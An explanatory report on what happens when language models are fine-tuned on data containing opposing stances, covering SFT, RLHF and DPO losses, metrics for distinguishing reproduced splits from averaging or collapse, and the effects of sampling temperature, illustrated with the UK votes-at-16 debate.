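# Fine-tuning language models on deliberately mixed or polarised stance data

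## What does it mean to train a model on both sides of an issue?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of how it should respond. These examples are usually roughly consistent with each other. Mixed stance data instead contains answers from opposing sides of one or more contested questions, either because a developer arranged it that way or because the people who wrote the answers disagree.

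The United Kingdom's current debate over votes at 16 is a convenient example. In *Votes at 16* (2026), the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government says that the Representation of the People Bill would lower the minimum voting age to 16 in every UK election, and that engaging people early will build lifelong participation. Llewelyn, in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*, reported that opponents in the House of Lords object that the Bill would let 16-year-olds vote but not stand for election. Bowles (2025), in *16 and 17 year olds will be able to vote*, reported a poll of 500 people aged 16 and 17 in which 51% wanted the lower voting age and 49% did not.

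Suppose a developer collects 1,000 short answers to the question "Should the voting age be lowered to 16?", 500 for and 500 against, and fine-tunes a model on all of them. The training split, p, is the share of answers in favour, which here is 0.5. The model's answers after fine-tuning depend on the training method, the prompt format, and the model's initial stance.

### Answers as probabilities

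For any prompt x, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer y, written π(y | x). Chat products usually draw an answer at random from these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers at different times, and a single answer is weak evidence of the model's position. The model's chance of taking the side in favour is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in favour. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into support, neutral and oppose, and describes a model's position on a topic by the average probability of each.

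Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these probabilities. The developer supplies prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of those answers by minimising the average of −log π(y | x), known as the cross-entropy loss. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the first round of training uses the same loss, but that in SFT developers normally leave the prompt out of it, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. In the voting-age example, the loss counts all 1,000 answers equally and takes no account of the fact that half of them contradict the other half.

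In preference training, a labeller picks the better of two answers, a and b. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. Under the usual assumption, the chance that a labeller prefers a to b is σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. If 1,000 labellers compare the same two answers, one for a position and one against it, and split 500 to 500, the best-fitting scores for the two are equal. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, often with the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

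That last step needs a brake, because a reward model is only accurate on text resembling what it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which preference training starts. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Suppose a reference model splits evenly on votes at 16 and its answers differ only in the side they take. Moving to 90% in favour adds a penalty of about 0.37β, and moving to 100% adds about 0.69β. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β lets modest differences in reward move it a long way. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses β for the inverse of this weight.

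Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began from the known solution to the penalised objective, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging it expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two language models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

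−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ),

where y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) thus raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

SFT followed by RLHF became the standard method after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. They wrote that the result reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. They left open how such models perform on inputs where people disagree about the desired behaviour, which is the situation that mixed stance data creates.

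Training recipes have since become more complex. Lambert describes an additional kind of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers, and 2026 pipelines that train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Controlled experiments on stance are much simpler, and Dierking and colleagues say explicitly that their set-up does not characterise deployed models, whose training combines many objectives.

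### What could come out

If we asked the fine-tuned model about the voting age 100 times, with no persona or perspective in the prompt, its answers would show its default stance. The table gives invented but plausible counts for a model that was mostly neutral before training.

| | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Reproduction | 49 | 3 | 48 |
| Averaging | 4 | 91 | 5 |
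| Collapse | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Little movement | 17 | 77 | 6 |

Under reproduction, one answer might argue that people old enough to work and pay tax should have a say in how the government spends the money, and the next that 16-year-olds lack the life experience to choose. Each answer takes a side, and the two sides appear at about the same rate as in the training data, though chance alone will often shift the count by about five in either direction. Under averaging, nearly every answer lays out both cases without choosing between them, although none of the 1,000 training answers did so. Under collapse, nearly all the answers take the same side, and an even training split gives no basis for predicting which.

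Training may also barely change the model, as in the last row. Its answers then reflect its earlier stance and almost nothing of the new data. Because the imaginary model was mostly neutral before training, this outcome looks much like averaging, and only a comparison with its earlier answers can distinguish the two. If the model had started strongly in favour, the same lack of change would look like collapse.

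Training on stance data can leave a model's stance almost unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supporting answer as preferred throughout one set of runs, and the opposing answer throughout another. After PPO, the probability that a small Llama 3 model supported immigration had changed by 0.00 in the supporting runs and −0.02 in the opposing runs. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and a smaller β allowed larger shifts. DPO on the same pairs moved the model considerably more. The labels within each run all favoured one side, so this was not mixed data. But if one-sided training can leave a model's stance almost unchanged, evenly divided training surely can too.

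### Three ways of mixing the sides

"Half for and half against" leaves open what the prompts look like, and this matters a good deal.

The developer can attach opposite answers to the same prompt. *X-stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) is a real dataset with this shape. It holds some 67,000 comments by candidates on more than 150 political questions, taken from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Each comment is labelled as in favour or against, with no neutral class. Asked whether Switzerland should seek a free trade agreement with the USA, one candidate wanted a deal with the country's second most important trading partner, while another feared for the quality of Swiss products. Vamvas and Sennrich built the dataset to train programs that recognise stances, but a model trained to generate the comments could not fit both with one fixed answer. It would have to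 spread its probability between them, and the SFT loss is lowest when the spread matches the data.

Alternatively, each prompt can appear once, with a single answer, while the sides vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose the developer words the voting-age question in 1,000 different ways and assigns the sides at random. A model can fit this data by ignoring the wording and answering each way half the time. It can also fit it by memorising which side went with each wording, in which case it will give a near-certain answer to every familiar prompt, even though the sides balance across the whole set. It is unclear how such a model would answer a new wording. If the prompts cover different issues and each issue has answers on only one side, such as for votes at 16 and against a trade deal, a model that learns the data perfectly will be one-sided on every question.

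Some preference data also has this second form. In one experiment, Dierking and colleagues trained a model toward one side of a cultural-value dimension, such as individualism against collectivism, and flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. Each question still had only one preferred answer, so the disagreement was between questions. They say balance across prompts is arguably the more natural goal, since users do not need a model to change its stance whenever somebody repeats a request. That is reasonable for a deployed assistant but not for a simulated survey, which has to reproduce the split on each question.

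Data can also be balanced overall but lopsided on individual questions. In the X-stance data, almost exactly 50% of the comments are in favour, but the share differs from question to question. When Vamvas and Sennrich tested a rule that always guesses the more common side of each question, it scored 62.9 out of 100 on their accuracy measure, where coin-flipping would score about 50. A model fine-tuned on such comments could split its answers evenly on every question and so misrepresent how the comments were split on many of them.

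The remaining option is to specify the speaker in the prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) used about 100,000 Smartvote comments, this time with each candidate's party. The system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, assigned the model a party and a reply language. In each training comparison, the preferred answer was a comment by a member of that party, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same issue by a member of another party. The same comment can therefore be preferred or rejected depending on the party named in the prompt.

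When the prompt names the speaker's party, most of the contradiction in the data disappears, though some remains because members of one party do not always agree. The model has to learn which speakers hold which positions, but the data doesn't specify what it should answer when the prompt names no speaker. X-stance omits the candidates' personal attributes, so comments from a single website can train a model either on conflicting answers to the same question or on positions linked to speakers, depending on whether the prompt includes the party.

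### Why anyone would want such data

One reason to train a model on both sides of an issue is to simulate surveys. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) defines the task as producing a distribution over a survey question's answer options that matches how the real population, or perhaps a demographic group, responded. Its models reply in free text, as if to an interviewer, and another model sorts the replies into the survey's categories. Other researchers train models for the task. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes four models on human responses to three large opinion surveys. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) starts from a small sample of real answers and also trains the model on how the distributions differ between people of different backgrounds. All this work aims to reproduce the answers people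 give, so a model that answered the ITV poll with 500 careful summaries of the debate would be a poor substitute for 500 teenagers.

Other developers want one model to serve people who disagree. Dierking and colleagues argue that people can reasonably want different answers to the same prompt, so a model should be able to act on the perspective appropriate to each user. Stammbach and colleagues were responding to a problem with ChatGPT, which gave nearly the same progressive answer whichever Swiss party they named. They wanted accurate statements of each party's view, which a second model could then combine into a balanced overview. For these purposes, a model must be able to express both sides, but not necessarily in proportion to how common each is in the population.

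Another aim is political neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) recounts that the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors in July 2025, and that companies have tuned their models against various tests of neutrality. It defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of equally. A developer with this aim may want averaging, but not every answer that looks neutral is adequate. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) distinguishes real balance from answers that avoid bias by saying almost nothing, or that list facts about both sides and end by noting that the debate continues.

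A model should not reproduce every split in public opinion. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Votes at 16, by contrast, is largely a dispute about values, so a model that argues each side half the time does not mislead anyone about a settled fact. Training data taken from a divided public will often contain factual questions and disputes about values, and the loss functions above treat them alike.

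## How can one tell a reproduced split from a neutral average or a collapse?

A model's average stance score can't distinguish a reproduced split from a neutral average or a collapse. Suppose an answer scores +1 if it is in favour, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is against, and three models answer each of ten contested questions 100 times. The first model always gives a neutral answer. The second argues in favour in half of its answers to each question and against in the other half. The third always argues in favour on five of the questions and always against on the other five. All three models have an average score of 0.

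| Model | Average score | Variance of all answers | Variance within a question | Variance between question averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided on every question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-sided on every question | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The variance of all the answers distinguishes the neutral model from the other two, but it is the same for both of those. Only the last two columns, which add up to the total variance, distinguish them. A model has within-question balance if its repeated answers to one question include both sides, and across-question balance if the sides it takes cancel out over a set of questions. The one-sided model in the table has across-question balance, although it has collapsed on every question.

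Whether that counts as a failure depends on the training data. A one-sided model is correct if each question in the data had answers on only one side, but it has lost one side if the data had answers on both sides of each question. One therefore has to compare the model's answers to each question with the training split for that question.

### Across-question balance in real models

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how balanced models' answers were across 46 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. They compared the base versions of three models, which had completed only the first round of training, with the instruction-tuned versions that developers release as assistants. They ran each version ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and kept its most common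 answer to each question. They scored that answer +1 if conservative and −1 if liberal, then calculated the variance across questions, which is 1 for an even mix of conservative and liberal answers.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The median voter scored 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61, so before instruction tuning the models were roughly as consistent as the median voter, or less, and afterwards they were as consistent as a strong partisan. For Qwen, the variances correspond to about 21 conservative answers out of 45 before tuning and 9 out of 46 afterwards.

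This result only measures balance across questions. Because Aldahoul and colleagues kept only the most common answer, a model that split six to four on every question would get the same score as one that always gave the majority answer. The drop in variance means the tuned models took the liberal side on more questions, but it doesn't show whether they also became more certain on each one. The comparison was exploratory, and the tuning was ordinary assistant training, so the comparison can't show what mixed stance data would do.

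In free conversation, too, an average can hide how often a model takes sides. Aldahoul and colleagues gave real users' political questions to several models and had a panel of three other models judge the answers. The original ChatGPT answers were 13% liberal, 6% conservative and 81% neutral, while Grok 4.1 Fast's were 20% liberal, 13% conservative and 66% neutral. The gap between liberal and conservative answers was almost the same, at 6.3 points for ChatGPT and 7.1 for Grok, but Grok took a side in a third of the conversations and ChatGPT in a fifth. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. With one answer per conversation, we can't tell whether Grok would have argued the other side if the user had asked again.

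### Collecting the answers

The most direct test of within-question balance is to ask the same question many times and classify the stance of each answer. Five repeats are too few, because a model split evenly between two stances will give five identical answers about once in every 16 attempts. The test is also important before fine-tuning, because many models already give nearly the same answer every time. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines how readily models defer to their users, 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 draws. The share may well differ for policy questions.

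Free-text answers need a classifier, or judge, which is normally another language model and makes mistakes. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark built on politicians' social media posts, warns that conclusions can depend on the choice of judge. In the conversation experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, agreement between pairs of judges averaged 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that treats every concession as neutrality would mark "Some 16-year-olds lack experience, but they pay tax and should have a vote" as neutral, although it is in favour. Such errors would make a reproduced split look like a neutral average. The obvious safeguard is to have people label a sample of the answers, including plenty that concede a point before taking a side.

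Multiple choice avoids the need for a classifier but limits what a model can express. Aldahoul and colleagues asked for a one-word answer, "Support" or "Oppose", so a model that would normally lay out both cases could not do so. When they asked the models to answer as a language model and not as a voter, several declined to take a position on many questions. A test for averaging therefore needs a neutral option or, better, free text. On agree-or-disagree scales, models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collected open answers as well. One can also word the statement both ways. A model that agrees both that the voting age should fall to 16 and that it should stay at 18 will seem evenly divided, but its answers are weak evidence of its stance.

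The order of the answer options can also affect the measured split. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale on survey questions and found that the average answer shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a for-or-against question, a shift of that size could turn a 60/40 split into 40/60. The effect appeared both with persona prompts and in OpinionGPT, which has fine-tuned components for different demographic groups, so fine-tuning on opinions had not removed it.

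The direction of the bias can change within one model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5 mini leaned 15.8 points toward the first option when it restated its view openly, but 23.3 points toward the last option when it had to answer yes or no. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute over whether models favour particular labels, such as "A", or particular positions in the list. Swapping which stance comes first should largely cancel either bias, and *GYROval* describes this as the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns only text.

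Averaging over both orders can also create a false result. The base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose", on every item. Combining the two orders therefore gives an exact 50/50 split on every question, which looks like perfect reproduction but contains no information about stance. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded the model. Anyone testing for reproduction should report the two orders separately before combining them.

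Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities often skip sampling and instead present the options, read off the probability that the next token, or piece of text, is "A" or "B", and rescale the two to add up to 1. This takes little compute and avoids sampling noise, but *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) points out that treating the result as a distribution of answers is an assumption. If "A" has a probability of 0.03 and "B" of 0.01, rescaling gives a 75/25 split, although 96% of the model's answers would begin with something else. One RLHF study discussed later had this problem. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities did not match what instruction-tuned models went on to write, and *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example from a Llama 2 chat model.

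Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of these methods in *Survey Response Generation*, producing 32 million simulated survey answers with ten open-weight models. They presented the answer options in four ways, with and without letter labels and in both orders, and checked how often a model's answers agreed across these formats. The table shows the agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect.

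| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Choice restricted to valid options | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities. They tested models that were imitating particular survey respondents, and they say the results have yet to be shown to apply to research on models' own behaviour. But there is no obvious reason why a model's default stance would be less sensitive to the format. The left-hand column is especially worrying here because many fine-tuning experiments use small models, and no method was reliable for them. Token probabilities are probably more reliable after fine-tuning on the same list of options, because that training teaches the model to begin its answer with one of them.

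Another approach is to ask the model to state the whole distribution, for example "55% for, 45% against". Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared this with asking the model to answer 20 times as a member of each group. They used GPT-4o mini, 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. The repeated answers were far too uniform, with a standard deviation 0.423 below that of real respondents on average, while the stated distributions were only 0.042 above it. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, also found that stated distributions were generally closer to human ones. This makes stated distributions useful for predicting polls but unsuitable for detecting collapse, since a model can correctly report that the public is divided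 while giving the same answer itself every time.

### Measuring the distance from the training split

Once each question has a distribution of answers, the next step is to measure how far it is from the training split. For example, a question might have p = 0.7, meaning that 70% of the training answers are in favour, 30% are against and none are neutral, while the fine-tuned model always answers in favour.

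The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint. If P is the training split, Q is the model's distribution and M is the average of the two, then

JS distance = √( ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M) ), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

Here M is 85% for and 15% against. The two KL terms are 0.104 and 0.234, their average is 0.169, and the square root is 0.41. Using the midpoint keeps the result finite when the model never takes one of the sides, whereas KL(P ‖ Q) would be infinite. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to 1. Some papers leave out the square root, which gives 0.17 for the same mismatch, and some also use natural logarithms, which gives 0.12.

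The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. With "against", "neutral" and "for" placed at −1, 0 and +1, 30% of the probability has to move two steps, which gives 0.6. Dividing by 2, the largest possible value, gives 0.3.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines the collision probability as the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and the collision ratio R as the model's collision probability divided by the target's. For the 70/30 training split, the target's collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that always gives the same answer has a collision probability of 1, so R = 1/0.58 = 1.72. An R above 1 means that the answers are too uniform, and an R below 1 means that they are too varied.

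The table applies all three measures to five possible models.

| For / neutral / against (%) | JS distance | Wasserstein (0 to 1) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 0 / 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 / 0 / 70 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1.72 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.72 |

The second row shows R's main weakness. A 70/30 split and a 30/70 split have the same collision probability, so a model that swaps the two sides gets a perfect score. R also gives averaging and collapse the same value. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* relies on R in its survey experiments, but it acknowledges that a typical value near 1 doesn't establish that the distributions match, and it also reports Jensen–Shannon figures.

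The two distances score the neutral model differently. Jensen–Shannon treats the stances as unrelated categories, so a model that is always neutral is as far as possible from data with no neutral answers. This suits options with no natural order, such as the 300 airports in Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. Kambhatla and colleagues prefer a Wasserstein score for survey answers because it accounts for their order. Oddly, though, always taking the majority side scores better here than always being neutral. A researcher who relied on the Wasserstein score alone could prefer a collapsed model to an averaging one without noticing.

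Gong and colleagues report the difference in means and the difference in standard deviations next to the Wasserstein distance. This works well for stances because the mean and standard deviation together distinguish every row of the table. The training split in the example has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.92. Swapping the sides changes the mean to −0.4 and leaves the standard deviation the same. Averaging gives a mean of 0 and collapse gives a mean of 1 or −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.

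These figures should be calculated for each question and then averaged. Pooling the answers first would give the one-sided model from the start of this section a perfect score. R also needs a correction when it rests on a small sample. If three people are in favour and two against, squaring the shares gives a collision probability of 0.52, but this counts each person as matching themselves. Among pairs of different people, the rate is 0.4. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* counts only pairs of different people in its human data, and a model's collision probability needs the same correction when it is estimated from a few sampled answers.

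### How sampling settings can imitate collapse

How often users see an answer can differ from the probability the model gives it, because most systems apply a temperature, T, when they choose each token. This raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and temperatures below 1 favour the tokens that are already most likely. Greedy decoding, usually called temperature 0, always takes the most likely token.

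Suppose that a single token, "Yes" or "No", settles the stance, and that the fine-tuned model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "Yes" becomes

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69.

If a model takes one side with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1, that probability rises to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.2 and to 1 under greedy decoding. The same model can therefore look like a fair reproduction of a 60/40 split or like a complete collapse. An exactly even split survives any temperature above 0, but fine-tuning will rarely produce one, and greedy decoding turns even a probability of 0.51 into 1. Greedy decoding can also make a split look like averaging. If the model opens with a neutral phrase 40% of the time and takes each side 30% of the time, greedy decoding gives only neutral answers.

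Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability, has a similar effect on minority stances. With a total of 0.9, a side whose opening token has a probability of 0.07 never appears if the other side's opening token has the remaining 0.93.

Many studies use low temperatures for good reasons. Aldahoul and colleagues wanted stable answers, so they set the temperature to 0 in their main comparison of 43 models, and the median agreement was above 0.95. Greedy decoding should produce such agreement even from a model with evenly divided probabilities, so it isn't evidence of collapse. To test whether training has reproduced a split, one should sample at a temperature of 1 without top-p, because this draws from the same probabilities that the SFT loss works on. Other settings are worth testing separately if users will encounter them.

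The calculation above is exact only when one token determines the stance. In free text, several openings can lead to the same side. Suppose a model starts with "No" 40% of the time, "Yes" 30% of the time, and "People" 30% of the time, and the answers starting with "People" always argue in favour. As before, 60% of its answers are in favour. At a temperature of 0.5, that share falls to 53%, and greedy decoding picks "No" every time. Lowering the temperature favours the minority side here because that side has the most common opening.

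Temperature is usually applied to each token without regard to what may follow, which *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls myopic. Adjusting the probabilities of whole answers instead would require a sum over every possible answer, which is not practical. Mattei and Loureiro use a two-token model to show that the two methods can give quite different results. The first token is close to a coin-flip. The second is also close to a coin-flip after the slightly more likely first token, but almost certain after the other. Lowering the temperature of each token makes the more likely first token more common, and because its continuations are more varied, the answers as a whole become more diverse over some range. They leave open how much this matters in real language models. For free-text arguments, then, there is no formula for converting a split observed at one temperature into the split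 at another, so the answers have to be sampled again.

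## Why should supervised fine-tuning reproduce the split?

The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer equals that answer's share of the training data. If half the answers are in favour, a model with the lowest possible loss argues in favour half the time.

A question with only two possible answers, "Yes" and "No", shows why. Let p be the share of "Yes" in the training data and q the model's probability of "Yes". The average loss is

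L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the loss, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. With an even split, the loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 1.204 at q = 0.9 and 2.308 at q = 0.99. It grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the model then gives almost no probability to half of the examples. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) notes that the loss equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant, so the loss is lowest when the two match, for any number of possible answers.

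A network outputs a score for each option, and with two options, q depends only on the difference between the scores. That difference is the log-odds, z = ln(q/(1 − q)), and the slope of the loss with respect to z is q − p. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the slope for each word is the model's probability minus the target probability. A single training example has a target of 1 for the word that appears and 0 for every other word. Each "Yes" therefore raises z by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each "No" lowers it by an amount proportional to q. At q = 0.9, one "No" moves z nine times as far as one "Yes". With an even split, a model that starts at q = 0.9 and subtracts q − 0.5 from z at each step reaches 0.76 after three steps and 0.54 after ten.

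This balance depends on the standard loss. Xie and colleagues describe variants that multiply the loss on each word by the model's own probability for it, so unlikely words count for less. In the two-answer case, the average change in z is proportional to q(1 − q)(2p − 1). With p = 0.5 this is zero for every q, so a model that starts at q = 0.9 stays there. With p = 0.6 it is always positive, and the model drifts toward answering "Yes" every time.

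### The cost of neutral answers

Suppose the training data contains no neutral answers, but the model gives them a share m of its probability and divides the rest between the sides in the right proportion. The probability of every training answer is then multiplied by 1 − m, which adds −ln(1 − m) to the loss. The added loss is 0.105 if a tenth of the model's answers are neutral, 0.693 if half are, and 2.303 if nine tenths are.

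The table applies the loss to the invented voting-age model from the start of the report. It treats the model's counts as probabilities and all answers on the same side as equivalent.

| | For / neutral / against (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15 / 80 / 5 | 2.45 |
| Reproduction | 49 / 3 / 48 | 0.72 |
| Averaging | 4 / 91 / 5 | 3.11 |
| Collapse | 96 / 2 / 2 | 1.98 |
| Little movement | 17 / 77 / 6 | 2.29 |

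Averaging has the highest loss, higher even than before training. If SFT on one-sided answers makes a model more neutral, it has made the model worse at the task it was trained on.

A language model assigns a separate probability to every answer, so it can fit both supporting and opposing examples without compromising between them. Opposite examples would cancel out in a model that predicts a single number, with +1 for support and −1 for opposition, because predicting 0 minimises its squared error on evenly split data. If some of the training answers are neutral, the best-fitting language model gives neutral answers at the same rate.

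### From one word to a whole argument

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so its loss is the sum of the losses for its words. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a model with the right probabilities for every next word also has the right probability for every complete text.

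Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 voting-age answers begin with "Yes", 250 with "No" and 450 with "Sixteen-year-olds". Of those 450, 200 go on to argue in favour and 250 against. Every "Yes" answer is in favour and every "No" answer is against, so the first word the model samples often settles which side it argues. If the model learns how common each opening is and how often "Sixteen-year-olds" leads to each side, the share of its answers in favour is 0.30 + 0.45 × (200/450) = 0.50.

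Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a language model may infer what situation probably produced the text so far, then predict what would come next in that situation. On this view, an opening "Yes" is evidence that the writer supports the change, so the model would predict that the rest of the answer supports it too.

Experiments on factual and reasoning questions also suggest that a few words settle many answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 said "Yes" or "No" before giving any explanation in 95.67% of its answers, and ChatGPT did so in 98.40%. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) examined two 8-billion-parameter models' answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, generating 200 new continuations for every likely next word at successive points in each answer. The distribution of final answers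 stayed nearly constant over long stretches and changed sharply at a few points, sometimes after a single token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that the deciding token doesn't have to state a position and could even be a space. Free-text arguments may well have similar turning points, but Bigelow and colleagues say that open-ended answers remain untested.

An answer can contradict itself if its later words depend too weakly on the early choice. For example, it might open with "Yes, the voting age should fall" and end by arguing that 16-year-olds lack the experience to vote. If a model has a 5% chance of changing sides at each of ten later sentences, about 40% of its answers will contain at least one change, even if it chose the opening word at exactly the right rate. The loss penalises this only lightly. If the training answers never change sides, the extra loss is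 about 0.51 per answer, or 0.0026 per word over 200 words. A model could therefore learn the style and vocabulary of both sides well before it learns to stick to one. Small models and short training runs are probably most at risk.

To get the overall split right, the model also has to choose its opening words based on the answers they are likely to lead to. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They group answers by meaning and call a model calibrated if, on the questions where it gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is correct 70% of the time. If the answer were correct only 60% of the time, making it slightly less likely on all those questions would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the loss. They also argue,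 without a complete proof, that ordinary training brings a model close to perfect calibration if it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. In a comparison of three models built on Mistral 7B, the SFT version was much better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. This suggests that SFT can get the probabilities of whole answers right, not just of single words. But calibration is an average over questions. A model that argues in favour 60% of the time on each of two questions would count as calibrated if the true shares were 50% and 70%, although it would be wrong about both.

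The mechanism can fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has finished reasoning. Base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems. The same could happen with stances if a model reasons through the arguments before choosing a side.

### How limited data distorts the split

A model trained on a limited number of examples will usually miss the target by some amount. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han examine whether these errors tend to make its answers too uniform. They take the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match, average it over many training runs, and subtract the target's collision probability. The result is the expected collision gap, which they break down as

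expected gap = variance + squared bias + alignment.

The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between training runs. The squared bias measures how far the average run is from the target. Neither can be negative, so both push toward answers that are too uniform. The alignment term is positive if the average run puts its excess probability mostly on answers that are common in the target, and negative if it puts it mostly on rare ones.

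Suppose a question has p = 0.7, which gives a collision probability of 0.58, and training ends at one of two equally likely values of q.

| Final q | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.005 | +0.040 | +0.090 |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.020 | −0.080 | −0.040 |

In the top row the answers are too uniform on average, while in the bottom row they are too evenly divided, so SFT has no built-in tendency toward collapse. An even split between two answers is an exception. If the model gives only those two answers, the alignment term is zero and any error makes the answers more uniform, whether the model ends at 0.6 or 0.4. The collision probability can fall only if the model also gives some neutral answers. A model at 45/10/45, for instance, has a collision probability of 0.415, compared with 0.5 for the data.

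Skobelev and colleagues also limit how large the gap can be. If P is the target distribution and Q the model's, then

|collision gap| ≤ √KL(P ‖ Q).

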